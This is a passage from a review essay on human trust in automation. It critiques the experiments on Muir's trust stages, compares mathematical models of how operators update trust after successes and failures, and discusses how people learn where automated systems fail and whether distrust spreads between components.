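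*Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?* (Long, Lee and colleagues, 2022) reports further experiments done in response to the 2021 failure. The first aimed to replicate the original in full. Lee's thesis mentions a replication in the United States, with the same program and questionnaire, that also found dependability to predict trust. It is probably part of the same work, and if so, a purely Japanese explanation of the result is less likely. However, these studies provide fewer independent confirmations than the number of titles suggests. The same five people wrote the 2021 and 2022 papers, and Lee notes that the results for the engineering students partly refer to a manuscript by Long and colleagues, so those results and the manuscript may share data.

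Lee also used the questionnaire in a driving simulator. Fifty-six drivers aged 19 to 75 supervised a car that kept its speed and lane and overtook slower traffic on a motorway. Half received a general description of the system, and the other half also learned why it might hand back control. They made a practice drive and four main drives. On the third main drive, the car gave them five seconds' notice to take over, either because of sudden fog (a system limitation) or for no visible reason on a bend (a malfunction). The drivers rated their trust six times in about 40 minutes. Trust rose over the early drives, averaged 62 out of 100 after the takeover and reached 68 after a last drive without faults. The number of drivers who said they trusted the car rose from 28 after they read the instructions to 46 by the end.

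Dependability was the best single predictor of trust in both groups at every point but one, with R-squared between .62 and .90. The exception was after the practice drive, when faith was a better predictor among the drivers with less information. The earliest ratings matter most for the question of order, because drivers gave them after reading the instructions but before seeing the car do anything. Dependability already had an R-squared of .76 in one group and .72 in the other, and the drivers cannot have inferred the car's dependability from its behaviour.

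That result would be a serious problem for Muir's hypothesis if the questionnaire measured what she meant by dependability, but there is reason to doubt that it did. In the thesis, the faith and dependability questions have the same wording: both ask how far drivers could count on the automation to do its job. This may be a misprint, since the two sets of answers differ. If it is not, the drivers answered the same question twice, and any comparison between faith and dependability in the simulator is meaningless.

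Lee attributes the change since 1996 to people now growing up with automation, so that they judge a new machine as a whole from the beginning. Consistent with this, the Tsukuba students left the pump in automatic mode for 64% of the time and the engineering students for 27%, compared with 12% in the original experiment. But the experiments, thirty years apart, also differ in country, language, training and pump rate, and Muir and Moray paid a bonus that Lee did not. Comparing them cannot show which difference mattered. Lee also suggests that the Tsukuba students found manual control hard and relied on the automatic pump because they doubted themselves, which would explain the heavy use equally well without any historical change.

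### Why the regressions leave the order open

The wording of the dependability question is a problem even on the milk plant. "To what extent can you count on the pump to do its job?" nearly paraphrases "To what extent do you trust the pump?" An operator who answers both similarly may only be using English or Japanese consistently. The questions about predictability and faith differ much more from the question about trust, so the wording alone gives dependability an advantage. The question is also about a pump, while Muir's concept concerns the whole machine. In the engineering study, Lee had to tell participants who had been thinking of the automatic controller or the entire plant to rate the pump system itself.

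Six or nine operators are far too few for comparing predictors of trust. If a rating's true correlation with trust were .7, the correlation in 95% of samples would fall between about −.26 and .96 with six people, and between roughly .07 and .93 with nine. Two equally good predictors could therefore easily show very different correlations, and a different one could rank highest at each stage.

Chance could produce a pattern that looks like development. If all three ratings are equally good and luck alone decides which comes out best at each of three independent stages, there are 27 possible sequences. In six of them, each rating comes out best exactly once, so an experimenter would find some orderly-looking progression more than a fifth of the time. It is harder to attribute to luck that dependability repeatedly came out best, especially as this also happened in groups of 28 drivers. The simplest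 explanation is still that the question about dependability resembles the question about trust.

The ratings also correlate with one another, because an operator who thinks well of the pump tends to mark every line towards the right. This overlap makes it hard for the regression to separate the ratings' contributions, so a small difference in one person's marks can change which rating appears to be the strongest predictor.

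A regression across people has a more basic weakness that larger samples would not fix. It explains differences in trust between operators, so it cannot show the effect of an expectation they all share. If every operator immediately sees that the pump is steady and rates its predictability at 90, these ratings cannot predict who trusts the pump more. Yet they might all stop trusting it as soon as it became erratic. A low R-squared for predictability in the first hour is therefore compatible with Muir's view that early trust depends on predictability.

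Comparing operators with one another can also hide how each operator's ratings change. For example, three operators might rate the pump's predictability at 40, 50 and 60 in the first session, and their trust in it at 70, 60 and 50. By the last session, each has raised both ratings by 20 points, so every operator's trust has risen with predictability. But a regression across the three operators at either session would show a perfect negative relationship, because the operator who finds the pump most predictable trusts it least. Muir's hypothesis is about the change within each operator, which none of the stage-by-stage regressions tests.

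*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) makes a related criticism of trust research in general. A single measurement treats two people with the same level of trust as alike, even if one is gaining trust and the other is losing it. Statistical methods can already separate differences between people from changes within them, and Yamani, Long and colleagues (2024) applied one to trust scales in *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs*.

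The experiments were also short and safe. The drivers had 40 minutes with the car. The pasteurizer students had several sessions, but the milk was simulated, so a spoiled batch did no harm. In couples, dependability is supposed to matter once people have something to lose, so operators with nothing at stake may never reach the stage that the theory describes. The timing of the last measurement is also uncertain in the engineering study, because the students met the nine plants in random order and the plant without errors came early for some and late for others.

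This dispute mixes three separate claims. The first is about which expectations operators form first, and the second is about which expectation matters most to their trust at a given time. The third is that operators infer their opinion of the machine from what it does. The regressions bear only on the second claim, and only weakly. A driver's opinion of a car's dependability may come from a leaflet on the first day and entirely from watching the car a month later, while her rating stays at 70 throughout.

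The evidence counts against a strict reading of the stages, in which operators have no view of the whole machine until they have learned to predict its parts. People will rate a machine's dependability as soon as someone asks, and their ratings correlate with how much they trust it. Experience probably revises an existing opinion more often than it forms a new one. The spread of distrust within a component suggests how this revision might happen, at least when the experience is bad.

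### A design that could settle it

A better experiment would ask operators to estimate probabilities instead of giving general ratings. For predictability, they would estimate how likely the pump is to deliver within 2% of the next request. For dependability, they would estimate how likely it is to perform functions they have not yet watched, such as restarting after a shutdown, under ordinary conditions. For faith, they would estimate how likely it is to work in circumstances unlike any they have seen, such as a failing power supply. Lee points to a sharper question about faith from Balfe and colleagues, who asked railway staff whether they would feel certain that the automation could cope even if they had no reason to expect it to. The experimenter could also check the operators' estimates against the pump's actual performance.

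About 200 operators might then supervise the plant twice a week for ten weeks, with pay that depends on their output. They would give their estimates before the first session and after every later one, and would also rate their overall trust in a question that doesn't reuse the wording of the others. The analysis would compare each operator's answers with her own average. It could then show whether her rating of the pump's predictability rises before or after her opinion of its untried functions.

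A clear sequence in time does not prove that one opinion caused the other, so operators would also have to be randomly assigned to different conditions. Some would get a pump with a constant error and others a pump with a variable error of the same average size, large enough to notice. The pumps would then differ in predictability but be equally inaccurate. Half of each group would read a favourable description of the pump before starting. Some operators would also see a long run of successes from the pump, and others an equally long run from an independent component. Afterwards, all of them would estimate how well the pump would restart.

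Muir's original order predicts that steady behaviour will first raise operators' estimates for the next request, and only later their estimates for restarting. Operators who watched the pump succeed should give higher estimates for its restart than those who watched something else succeed, and the gap should widen over the weeks. If operators instead begin by judging the automation as a whole, the favourable description should raise their estimates for untried functions before the first session, and experience should then correct those estimates one function at a time. If the dependability question in the old studies mostly measured trust again, the new estimates should predict trust much less well than the old ratings did, in both the first and last weeks.

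## How do successes and failures add up to one judgement?

An operator revises her opinion of a machine as it works or fails, and after a hundred good results and three bad ones she can still say how much she trusts it overall. Since 1992 researchers have written equations for how she combines these results into one judgement. The equations predict overall trust, not dependability in Muir's sense, but ratings of the two were so close on the rebuilt milk plant that an account of one is a fair guide to the other. In some models the effect of each event fades with time, while in others every event stays in the record permanently. The two kinds of model give different predictions about the effect of long experience on an operator.

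### Lee and Moray: events that fade

John Lee and Neville Moray based their 1992 model on an experiment with a simulated juice pasteurization plant. As *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* describes it, participants controlled two pumps and a heater, each of which they could run automatically or by hand. They completed 60 trials over three days, the first ten as training, and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after each trial. On trials 26 and 40, a pump failed to respond accurately. Trust rose gradually while the pump worked and fell sharply after each fault.

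Lee and Moray first tried an ordinary regression, which predicted trust from the plant's current performance and any current fault. It had no memory, so a fault could not affect trust once it was over. But as John Lee (1992) reports in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, his dissertation, the effects of faults spread over several trials. The time-series model allows for this. Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023), in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, write it as:

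T(t) = φ₁T(t−1) + A₁P(t) + A₁φ₂P(t−1) + A₂F(t) + A₂φ₃F(t−1) + a(t)

T(t) is trust on trial t, P is the plant's performance (its output divided by its input), and F is whether a fault occurred. The coefficient φ₁ sets how much trust carries over from the previous trial. A₁ and A₂ are the weights of performance and faults, φ₂ and φ₃ set how much the previous trial's performance and fault directly affect current trust, and a(t) is random noise.

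Suppose, with invented values, that an operator's trust has settled at 8 out of 10 and that φ₁ is 0.6. A fault lowers her trust by 2 points at once (A₂ = −2), and a quarter of that effect counts again on the next trial (φ₃ = 0.25). If performance stays constant, her trust falls to 6.0, then rises to 6.3, 7.0, 7.4 and 7.6 over the next four trials. After ten trials it is almost back to 8.

Because the coefficients are fixed, the same fault would lower her rating by 2 points on trial 26 or on trial 2,600. A long record of good work does not soften the effect of a new fault, and the effect of a long run of bad work eventually fades. That seems wrong for a judgement supposed to rest on accumulated experience, though it may be close to right over three days in a laboratory.

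Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues object that the model doesn't explain why trust should be a linear sum of these terms, and that it needs measured performance and faults as inputs. Lane centring gives a driver no efficiency score comparable to a plant's output figure, and someone would have to decide whether a slight wobble in the lane is a fault, poor performance or neither.

### Trust set against self-confidence

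In 1994 Lee and Moray gave the rule that operators used the automation when their trust in it exceeded their self-confidence, and otherwise took over. In Lee's dissertation, a time-series model based on trust, self-confidence and each operator's bias explained between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in how operators used the plant's automatic controllers. A further experiment with different faults gave similar results.

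These percentages measure how well the model predicts use, not how well successes and failures predict trust. Part of the fit also comes from individual biases, the operators' steady leanings towards automatic or manual control, which Lee found corresponded to their general attitudes to automation.

Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues summarize a 2006 model by Gao and Lee that compares an operator's trust in automation with her self-confidence. Trust moves a fraction of the way towards her current belief about what the automation can do, and self-confidence moves in the same way towards her belief about her own ability. Her preference for automation is trust minus self-confidence. If her trust is 7 and her self-confidence is 6, a fault that lowers her trust to 5 will make her take over. A colleague with the same trust but a self-confidence of 3 will leave the automation on after the same fault.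 A single fault can therefore change the behaviour of the few operators whose trust is only slightly above their self-confidence, while the others keep using the automation even though their trust has fallen just as far.

### Guo and Yang: events that accumulate

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, replaced fading memory with two running counts. Each success adds a fixed weight to the first count, and each failure adds a different weight to the second. The counts define a Beta distribution, which is a probability curve over values from 0 to 1. Predicted trust is its mean, which equals the success count divided by the sum of the two counts.

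The starting counts represent the operator's opinion before she has any experience with the automation. In this example, both start at 2, each success adds 1 and each failure adds 3.

| What the operator has seen | Success count | Failure count | Predicted trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 10 successes | 12 | 2 | 0.86 |
| 10 successes, then 1 failure | 12 | 5 | 0.71 |
| The same, then 18 more successes | 30 | 5 | 0.86 |
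| 100 successes | 102 | 2 | 0.98 |
| 100 successes, then 1 failure | 102 | 5 | 0.95 |

One failure after ten successes lowers judged dependability by 0.15, and it takes 18 further successes to make up the loss. After a hundred successes, the same failure lowers it by only about 0.03, because the three units the failure adds are a small part of a large total. In this model, unlike in Lee and Moray's equation, a long record of success reduces the effect of a failure.

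Although the later failure lowers the operator's judgement of the automation only slightly, she needs 153 more successes to get back to exactly where she was. Every event stays in the counts at full weight, so the effect of a failure shrinks only as successes accumulate.

For the same reason, the order of events does not affect the operator's final judgement. If the failure comes first, it lowers her judgement from 0.50 to 0.29, a bigger drop than when it comes after ten successes. But after ten successes and one failure, she is at 0.71 in either order. In Lee and Moray's model, by contrast, the last few trials matter most, so a recent failure leaves her with less trust than an old one.

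In the Beta model, if the machine's reliability stays at r and the weights for success and failure are w_s and w_f, trust approaches r·w_s / (r·w_s + (1 − r)·w_f). With equal weights, this equals r. With the weights in the example, trust approaches 0.75 for a machine that works 90% of the time and 0.44 for one that works 70% of the time.

Guo and Yang tested the model on 39 people who steered four simulated drones while looking for threats in the images the drones sent back. The drones' threat detection was 70%, 80% or 90% reliable, and participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials. The model learned typical weights from 38 people, then predicted the remaining person's ratings using that person's first ten ratings and one in every ten after that. Its average error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for a version of Lee and Moray's model and 0.139 for a third model.

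That is a real advantage, but Guo and Yang had altered the two rival models so that all three used only the drones' performance. The regular ratings also contributed to some of the accuracy. The error was 0.059 when participants reported their trust every second trial and 0.085 when they did so every twenty-fifth. Neither rival model used the simplest possible rule, that trust stays at the person's last rating. Without that comparison, it is hard to say how much of the accuracy comes from counting successes and failures.

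The counts also leave out much of what operators notice. Operators on the milk plant regained trust in a pump with a constant error once they understood the error, even though it continued. The counts also don't distinguish a failure in fog from a failure in sunshine, even if every failure so far has happened in fog.

### Does a failure count for more than a success?

Researchers often say that trust is hard to build and easy to lose. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* gives the clearest figures on this. Seventy-five people looked at 150 pictures, did a short writing task meant to disrupt their memory, and then had to pick the picture they had seen from each of 40 pairs. For each pair, they answered, saw advice from an automated aid that was 70%, 80% or 90% reliable, and then gave a final answer. They then learned whether they were right and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100.

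| First answer | Aid's advice | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

Wrong advice moved trust about three times as far as right advice. Even an operator who weighed every event equally would show this pattern, so it need not reflect a bias against machines. Suppose her counts are 8 successes and 2 failures, each with a weight of 1, so that her trust is 0.80. Another success would raise it to 0.82, and another failure would lower it to 0.73. The failure moves her trust four times as far because she already expected success and so learns more from a failure.

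A trust rating stays level only if its rises and drops balance. If an aid is right four times out of five, each drop must be four times as large as each rise, or trust will keep drifting upwards. A ratio of three to one is therefore not evidence that people overreact to failure, unless the aid is wrong more than a quarter of the time.

The weights that Guo and Yang estimated are better evidence, because their model accounts for the person's current level of trust. For most participants, a failure still weighed more than a success, though how much more is uncertain. In the picture experiment, average trust after the last trial was 57, 74 and 82 for the three levels of reliability. If we make the generous assumption that these ratings had settled and can be read as probabilities, they imply that a failure weighs between 1.4 and 2 times as much as a success. The threefold weight in the worked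 example would have produced ratings of 44, 57 and 75.

### Which failures count for more?

Participants in the picture experiment gave the aid more credit when it was right and they had been wrong (1.9 points) than when both had been right (1.2). They also seemed to mark it down more for a mistake they had avoided (5.0 points) than for one they had also made (4.2), though this difference could be due to chance (p = .07). The operator's own ability therefore affects how she revises her trust, which complicates Gao and Lee's model, where self-confidence is simply subtracted from trust.

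The final outcome mattered too. When participants had first answered correctly, the aid lost 5.0 points for wrong advice if their final answer was wrong and 3.7 if it was right. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* interprets this difference as outcome bias, the habit of judging a decision by its result. But the participants who ended up wrong had followed the bad advice, while those who stayed right had ignored it, so the extra 1.3 points may reflect the experience of being misled rather than a general tendency to blame the aid for bad results.

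People also judge automation more harshly when it fails on a task they find easy, as Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues report from work by Madhavan and others. An operator has some reason to do this if she is trying to infer a lasting quality of the aid. Suppose a good aid fails on 1% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones, while a poor aid fails on 20% and 40%. If she thinks the two equally likely, one failure on a hard task lowers her probability of having a good aid to 33%, but one failure on an easy task lowers it to about 5%. The reasoning holds only if the same tasks are easy for people and for the machine. A camera system may misread a road sign with a sticker on it that people read easily, and still judge distances very well.

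Alarm systems can fail by sounding when nothing is wrong or by staying silent when something is. Zuniga, McCurry and Trafton, in *A Process Model of Trust in Automation*, describe a comparison by Dixon and colleagues of one system prone to false alarms and another prone to misses. Misses made people less willing to treat silence as a sign that all was well. False alarms made them less willing to trust silence and also less willing to act on an alarm. It is odd that false alarms reduced trust in silence, since a system that never misses anything is completely trustworthy when silent. This suggests that people judged the whole system by one kind of error, much as operators in the milk plant extended their distrust from one function of a component to another.

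Zuniga and colleagues' own experiment seems to show the opposite, that people may ignore errors. Sixty students kept a drill on a moving target and switched to a hidden screen to send off a cart whenever it was full. A tone was meant to signal when the cart was ready. The experimenters built four alarms that were equally good at telling full carts from empty ones but differed in how readily they sounded. The alarm that sounded most readily detected 91% of full carts and gave false alarms for 15% of the others, while the one that sounded least readily detected 67% and gave false alarms for 3%.

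The students responded to about 97% of alarms, whichever system they had. More alarms meant more checks, and neither false alarms nor misses had any clear effect on behaviour. Zuniga and colleagues reproduced this with a computer model that did not track how often the alarm was right. When the model found a full cart, it became slightly more likely to repeat what it had just done, either waiting for the tone or looking without one. The model fitted the number of checks after an alarm very well (R² = .98), but across only four conditions.

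The result is better evidence of how little students lost by checking than of how much they trusted the alarm. The drill earned 3 minerals a second and a full cart earned 100, so a four-second check meant giving up 12 minerals. Since every alarm was right more often than not, the average check brought in at least 50. Even a student who thought poorly of the alarm would have been wise to answer it. Zuniga and colleagues also suspect that their finding arose because students lost so little by checking.

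### Early failures, late failures and recovery

Guo and Yang noticed that most of their participants' ratings varied at first and then settled, as the growing counts predict. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* reviews work by Manzey and colleagues, who found that trust still fell sharply after one or two failures among 20 successes. Twenty successes may be too few to give much protection. Kraus et al. tracked trust in finer detail in simulator experiments, and their results fit neither model well.

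In one experiment, 31 people rode in a simulated Level 3 car, which drives itself on the motorway but sometimes asks the driver to take over. They played Tetris while the car drove and rated their trust from 1 to 7 after each of seven overtaking manoeuvres. Halfway through, the car malfunctioned for 16 of them. It gave a warning, slowed down and stopped at the side of the road, and they drove by hand until the automation was available again. Average trust among these 16 fell from 5.69 to 5.06, then rose to 5.74 after the next overtaking manoeuvre. By the seventh it had reached 5.99, compared with 5.72 among those who had seen no malfunction, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

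If failures weigh three times as much as successes, the Beta model needs about 11 successes to produce the recovery that these drivers showed after one manoeuvre. The drivers may have forgiven the malfunction because the car stopped safely. It is also unclear what should count as one success. Between the malfunction and the next rating, the car changed lanes, kept its distance and held its course for some time, which a driver might count as one good result or as dozens. The experimenter divided experience into trials in the drone and picture tasks, but operators outside the laboratory have to do this themselves, and nobody knows how they do it.

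The requests to take over are even harder to explain. Kraus et al. included one early in the drive and one at the end. The first lowered average trust from 5.52 to 5.28, but it soon returned to 5.52. After the second, trust fell from 5.72 to 5.12 and then to 5.02 in the group without a malfunction, and from 5.99 to 5.80 and then to 5.50 in the group that had seen one.

Under the Beta model, the later request should have reduced trust less. Instead, the loss of trust lasted longer, and the immediate drop was largest among the people whose car had driven perfectly in between. Perhaps a long run of success had led them to expect that the car would no longer need them. The evidence is weak because the groups had only 15 and 16 members, the last questionnaire was longer than the ones before it, and there was little further driving in which trust could recover. The car was also designed to request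 a takeover at its limits, so some drivers may have counted the request as a failure and others as the system working properly.

The second experiment, with 47 people, tested whether an explanation reduces the loss of trust after a malfunction. Some drivers learned beforehand that glare from large white surfaces could interfere with the sensors, and saw a malfunction in a practice drive. When the car later malfunctioned, their trust hardly changed, from 5.75 to 5.67. Among drivers who had neither the explanation nor the practice, trust fell from 5.60 to 5.13 and then recovered to 5.55.

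This experiment combined practice with explanation, so it cannot separate their effects. But everyone in the first experiment had also seen an unexplained malfunction in practice, and their trust still dropped by 0.63 when it happened again. This suggests that the explanation mattered, although the groups in the second experiment had only 11 and 12 drivers and the two experiments differed in other ways. If it did matter, the effect of a failure on trust depends on what the operator already expects, so a driver who knows about glare learns little from a failure that glare explains.

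### Automation that improves

Both models predict that trust will rise as a machine gets better. Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues tested this online with 98 people, who judged whether a pattern of coloured squares was mostly blue or mostly orange. An automated aid gave its recommendation first, and the pattern appeared for 1.2 seconds. Each person completed six blocks of 50 trials. For 53 people the aid's reliability rose in steps from 50% to 100%, and for the other 45 it fell from 100% to 50%.

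Each group saw 225 correct recommendations and 75 wrong ones, in opposite order. Trust fell in both groups, and Dalhousie University's *Most people dont trust automation*, a post about the study, adds that users of the improving aid never regained any of it. With the weights from the worked example, however, the Beta model predicts that trust will rise from 0.26 after the first block to 0.50 after the last in the improving group, and fall from 0.96 to 0.50 in the other. A model with fading memory predicts that the improving group will finish with more trust than the other, because its most recent experience is the best.

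In a second experiment, 49 people used an aid whose reliability started at 70% and reached 100% in the fourth block. Their trust rose over those four blocks and then levelled off. Rittenberg and colleagues conclude that people should start using automation only once it is reasonably reliable. An earlier review of such aids found that when reliability is below roughly 70%, people do no better with help than without it.

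The practical advice may be sound, but the experiment is not good evidence that a bad start does permanent harm. Participants never found out whether the aid or their own answer was right, and they could hardly check for themselves because the patterns were so close to even (51 squares to 49). Someone who is right 70% of the time without help will disagree with a perfect aid on 30% of trials. If she trusts her own answers, she will count all of these as the aid's mistakes. In the models, the operator knows the result of each trial, but here she had only her own uncertain opinion.

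This would also explain why the aid's reliability affected trust more among people who were more confident in themselves, since they had something to compare the advice with. Participants became more accurate as the aid did, even as their trust fell, so they were probably following advice they said they did not trust.

Better feedback would help only up to a point, because small changes in reliability are hard to detect. An aid that improves from 80% to 90% reliability will be right, on average, 40 times out of 50 before the change and 45 times out of 50 after it. Chance alone typically shifts that difference by three or four, so even someone who counted carefully could not be sure that reliability had changed. People nevertheless form judgements on too little evidence, as participants did when judging a simulated robot's reliability in the virtual-reality experiment reported in *Difficulties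 in Perceiving and Understanding Robot Reliability Changes* (2024).

### One equation or many?

An average curve may not describe any one person. Guo and Yang sorted their 39 participants by how well the model fitted them and how much they trusted the drones, and found three types. Most behaved roughly as the model predicts. A second group, the oscillators, gave ratings that swung widely throughout. The third group, four disbelievers, reported very low trust almost all the time, whatever the drones did. No weighting of successes and failures explains much about the disbelievers' ratings, because successes hardly affected them.

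Recent models deal with these differences by fitting separate values for each person. Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, return to fading memory but use different equations for good and bad performance, so trust can fall quickly and recover slowly without any counting. They estimated the values from 51 people who supervised a simulated team of robots searching for survivors. Supervisors could spread the robots out to search faster or draw them together to detect survivors more reliably.

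Williams and colleagues fitted the model to each individual, to clusters of similar people and to everyone together. They suggest that the cluster version may suit working systems, since it could track a supervisor's trust without her having to rate it very often. Assigning someone to a cluster takes fewer ratings than estimating all the model's values for her individually. But the values do not change with experience, so a failure lowers trust as much after a thousand successes as after ten.

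Jeevanandam and Jain (2025), in *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance*, fitted a model to each of 16 drivers in a simulator. It has separate equations for trust, perceived risk and mental workload, which all respond to whether the car is passing through roadworks. The model predicts that a driver will use the automation if her trust is high enough, her perceived risk low enough or her workload high enough, with thresholds that differ from person to person. It fitted several drivers well, but not all. Trust, perceived risk or both determined most drivers' reliance, and workload mattered for only one. Jeevanandam and Jain estimated the model's parameters for each driver from the same drive they used to check the fit, so they have not tested its predictions on a new drive.

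The automation in this experiment never failed. A model that counts successes and failures would therefore predict steadily rising trust, with no difference between an empty street and one full of workmen. In Jeevanandam and Jain's model, trust instead depends on how difficult the road is, and the car's record is left out.

Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues recommend models that combine several timescales. For trust, this could mean a fast component that drops after a failure and soon recovers, as trust did after the malfunction in the first experiment by Kraus et al., and a slow component that builds up over the whole record. Such a model could explain why the effect of a single fault fades quickly while a long history still matters. But it would have too many values to estimate from the 40 or 100 ratings that one operator gives in an afternoon. Also, nobody in these experiments used the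 automation for longer than three days.

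## How do operators learn where a system fails?

A driver can know how often her lane centring fails without knowing when it will fail next. The trust models that count successes and failures, or give older ones less weight, cover only how often it fails. To decide when to watch the system, she needs to know its error boundary, which separates the situations it handles from those in which it fails.

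### A rate and a boundary

Suppose lane centring succeeds on 99% of bends in clear weather and 60% in rain, and one bend in ten is driven in rain. Its overall success rate is 0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 60%, or about 95%. A driver who knows only that figure expects one failure in twenty bends whatever the weather, but in rain lane centring fails on two in five.

Suppose that watching a bend closely takes a driver one unit of effort and that an unnoticed failure does harm equal to ten units. Watching is worthwhile whenever the chance of failure is above 10%. A driver who thinks the chance is always 5% never watches, and over 100 bends she suffers about 49 units of harm from unnoticed failures. A driver who watches only in rain uses 10 units of effort and suffers about 9 units of harm from failures in clear weather. Her total of about 19 units is less than half the first driver's, although both may know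 that the car succeeds 95% of the time.

Where a system fails is harder to learn than how often it fails, because sorting the evidence by condition leaves less of it for each one. A driver's hundred bends include only ten in rain, and about one driver in six would see the car manage at least eight of those ten. Unless the driver provokes failures on purpose, she has to wait for more rain. She also does not know beforehand that rain is what matters. She will see only about five failures, and they may have other things in common by chance. If she notices ten irrelevant features, each present on half of all bends, there is a nearly even chance that at least one will be present in all five failures or absent from all five.

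Trust can vary with circumstances such as the weather. Cohen, Masalonis and Parasuraman have studied this as situation-specific trust, which is one form of the specificity that Lee and See describe. A single rating of how much a driver trusts her car would not show this variation.

### Learning a boundary by trial and error

*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) tested how well people learn an error boundary that was built for the study. Online workers decided whether objects on a simulated assembly line were defective. For each object, an AI system called Marvin made a recommendation, and the worker could accept it or press a button that computed the right answer. Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16, and computing earned nothing. The rule for which objects were defective was random, so workers could make money only by learning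 when Marvin was wrong. At these rates, accepting pays only if Marvin is right more than 80% of the time.

In one version, Marvin was wrong about every small circle and right about everything else. Bansal and colleagues traced how one worker learned this. After an expensive mistake, she began to override Marvin on small red circles, but then lost money on small blue ones. She learned to override those too, made another mistake on a small red circle, and finally treated all small circles alike. Most of her mistakes came before round 45. Her early rule was too narrow, but rejecting Marvin's advice on every small object would have been too broad.

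Workers earned more when Marvin failed on one combination of features, such as red squares, than when it failed on two, such as red squares and small circles. Their scores also generally fell when the objects had more visible features. Both differences may be because there were more possible rules to consider. If objects have three features with two possible values each, there are 12 rules of the form "red and square". With five features there are 40, and with three features but two such combinations there are 66 pairs of rules. However, scores rose when a single combination included more features, which Bansal and colleagues attribute to the errors becoming more specific.

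They also made some boundaries partly random. The table shows the four versions and the average pay for accepting Marvin's advice, calculated from the payoffs.

| Marvin's error rate inside the boundary | Error rate outside it | Average pay for accepting inside | Average pay for accepting outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | −16 cents | +4 cents |
| 85% | 0% | −13 cents | +4 cents |
| 70% | 0% | −10 cents | +4 cents |
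| 85% | 15% | −13 cents | +1 cent |

In the first three versions, the share of workers who made the best choice rose with practice towards 100%. In the fourth, it stayed close to 50%. Errors on both sides make the boundary harder to find, since any one of them may make a correct rule look wrong. But workers in the fourth version also had less reason to look for the boundary, because even someone who knew it perfectly would earn only a quarter as much from each object she accepted.

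Bansal and colleagues conclude that two equally accurate systems can produce different results once people work with them, and that a slightly less accurate system may be the better choice if its errors are easier to anticipate. For example, under Marvin's payoffs, a worker who always accepts the answers of a system that is right about 95 of 100 objects, with unpredictable errors, earns 300 cents. With a system that is right about 92 and wrong only about small circles, she earns 240 cents before she learns to override it on small circles and 368 cents afterward.

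The experiment probably makes learning look easier than it is. Each condition had 25 workers, and Bansal and colleagues dropped the lowest-scoring quarter to remove people who were not trying, which would also remove people who tried but never found the rule. The workers got feedback after every choice and could always obtain the right answer, which few drivers or pilots can do. They could also see the features that mattered. Bansal and colleagues point out that a doctor and an AI system may have different information about the same patient, so errors that follow a strict pattern in the system's data can look random to the doctor.

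Operators who know which conditions make a system fail can sometimes keep it out of them. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a user study in which participants worked with an AI system in a simulated battle. The researchers had planted faults in the system, including one that stopped it attacking whenever an enemy was in the bottom left quadrant and the player had an odd number of marines. A participant who understood this fault could position units to draw the enemy out of that quadrant and then leave the system on, which would not have been possible knowing only how often the system failed.

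### Does distrust stay with the faulty part?

Sometimes one controller in a system fails while another works, and the operator has to work out which one to trust less. Researchers call her trust component-specific if she loses trust only in the faulty part, and system-wide if the fault also changes her trust in the other parts. In early experiments with simulated plants, distrust stayed with the faulty component, but most later experiments have found that it spreads.

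In *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, Keller and Rice had 36 people do a tracking task in a simulated drone flight while monitoring two gauges, each with its own automated aid. According to *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* (Rice, Winter and colleagues, 2016), the aids were 100%, 85% or 75% reliable, and an unreliable aid lowered trust in a reliable one. The unreliable aid made up half of that system, but distrust still spread in later experiments with four gauges and then eight. With eight gauges, false alarms from the unreliable aid spread more distrust than misses did.

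Making the parts of a system look different has not been enough to keep a fault in one from affecting trust in the others. *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez, Watkins and Pak, 2022) reviews two experiments. In one, four drones differed in colour, wing shape and size. In the other, participants received feedback on each component. The feedback kept people from trusting all the components equally, but one bad component still reduced trust in the good ones.

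Rice and colleagues found that distrust spread from one device to others even when people only imagined a failure. They asked 94 people to picture a four-hour flight, and told some of them that the oxygen masks had dropped by mistake. Those people also trusted the autopilot, flaps, landing gear and seat video monitor less. A second survey of 120 people had a similar result with a rental car whose low-fuel light came on when the tank was almost full. Of the personal characteristics the researchers measured, only strong negative feelings about failing automation predicted how far distrust spread. These feelings explained 21% of the differences between people in the first survey and 18% in the second.

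Some of this spread of distrust is reasonable if parts share a cause of failure, such as poor maintenance, though Rice and colleagues treat it as a powerful bias. If one aircraft in twenty is badly maintained, and any given device is faulty on 10% of those aircraft and 1% of the others, the chance that the autopilot is faulty is about 1.5% before the masks drop. It rises to about 4% afterwards, because the aircraft is now more likely to be badly maintained. The passenger should trust the autopilot less, but still far more than the masks. The surveys gave respondents no information about shared causes, so the results cannot show how much of the lost trust was unjustified. In the gauge experiments each aid had its own reliability, so participants had less reason to lower their trust in the good ones.

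Lopez and colleagues tried giving each component its own voice. Eighty-two students used a simulated phone app to set the lights in four rooms of a house, either by hand or through a voice assistant. Half had one assistant for all four rooms, and the other half had four assistants with different names and voices. The automation worked perfectly for 12 trials, and then the living-room lights failed 40% of the time for the remaining 48. After each phase, students rated their trust in each room's automation from 0 to 100.

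| | Living room, before → after | Average of the other three rooms, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| One voice | 47 → 21 | 46 → 65 |
| Four voices | 45 → 24 | 45 → 42 |

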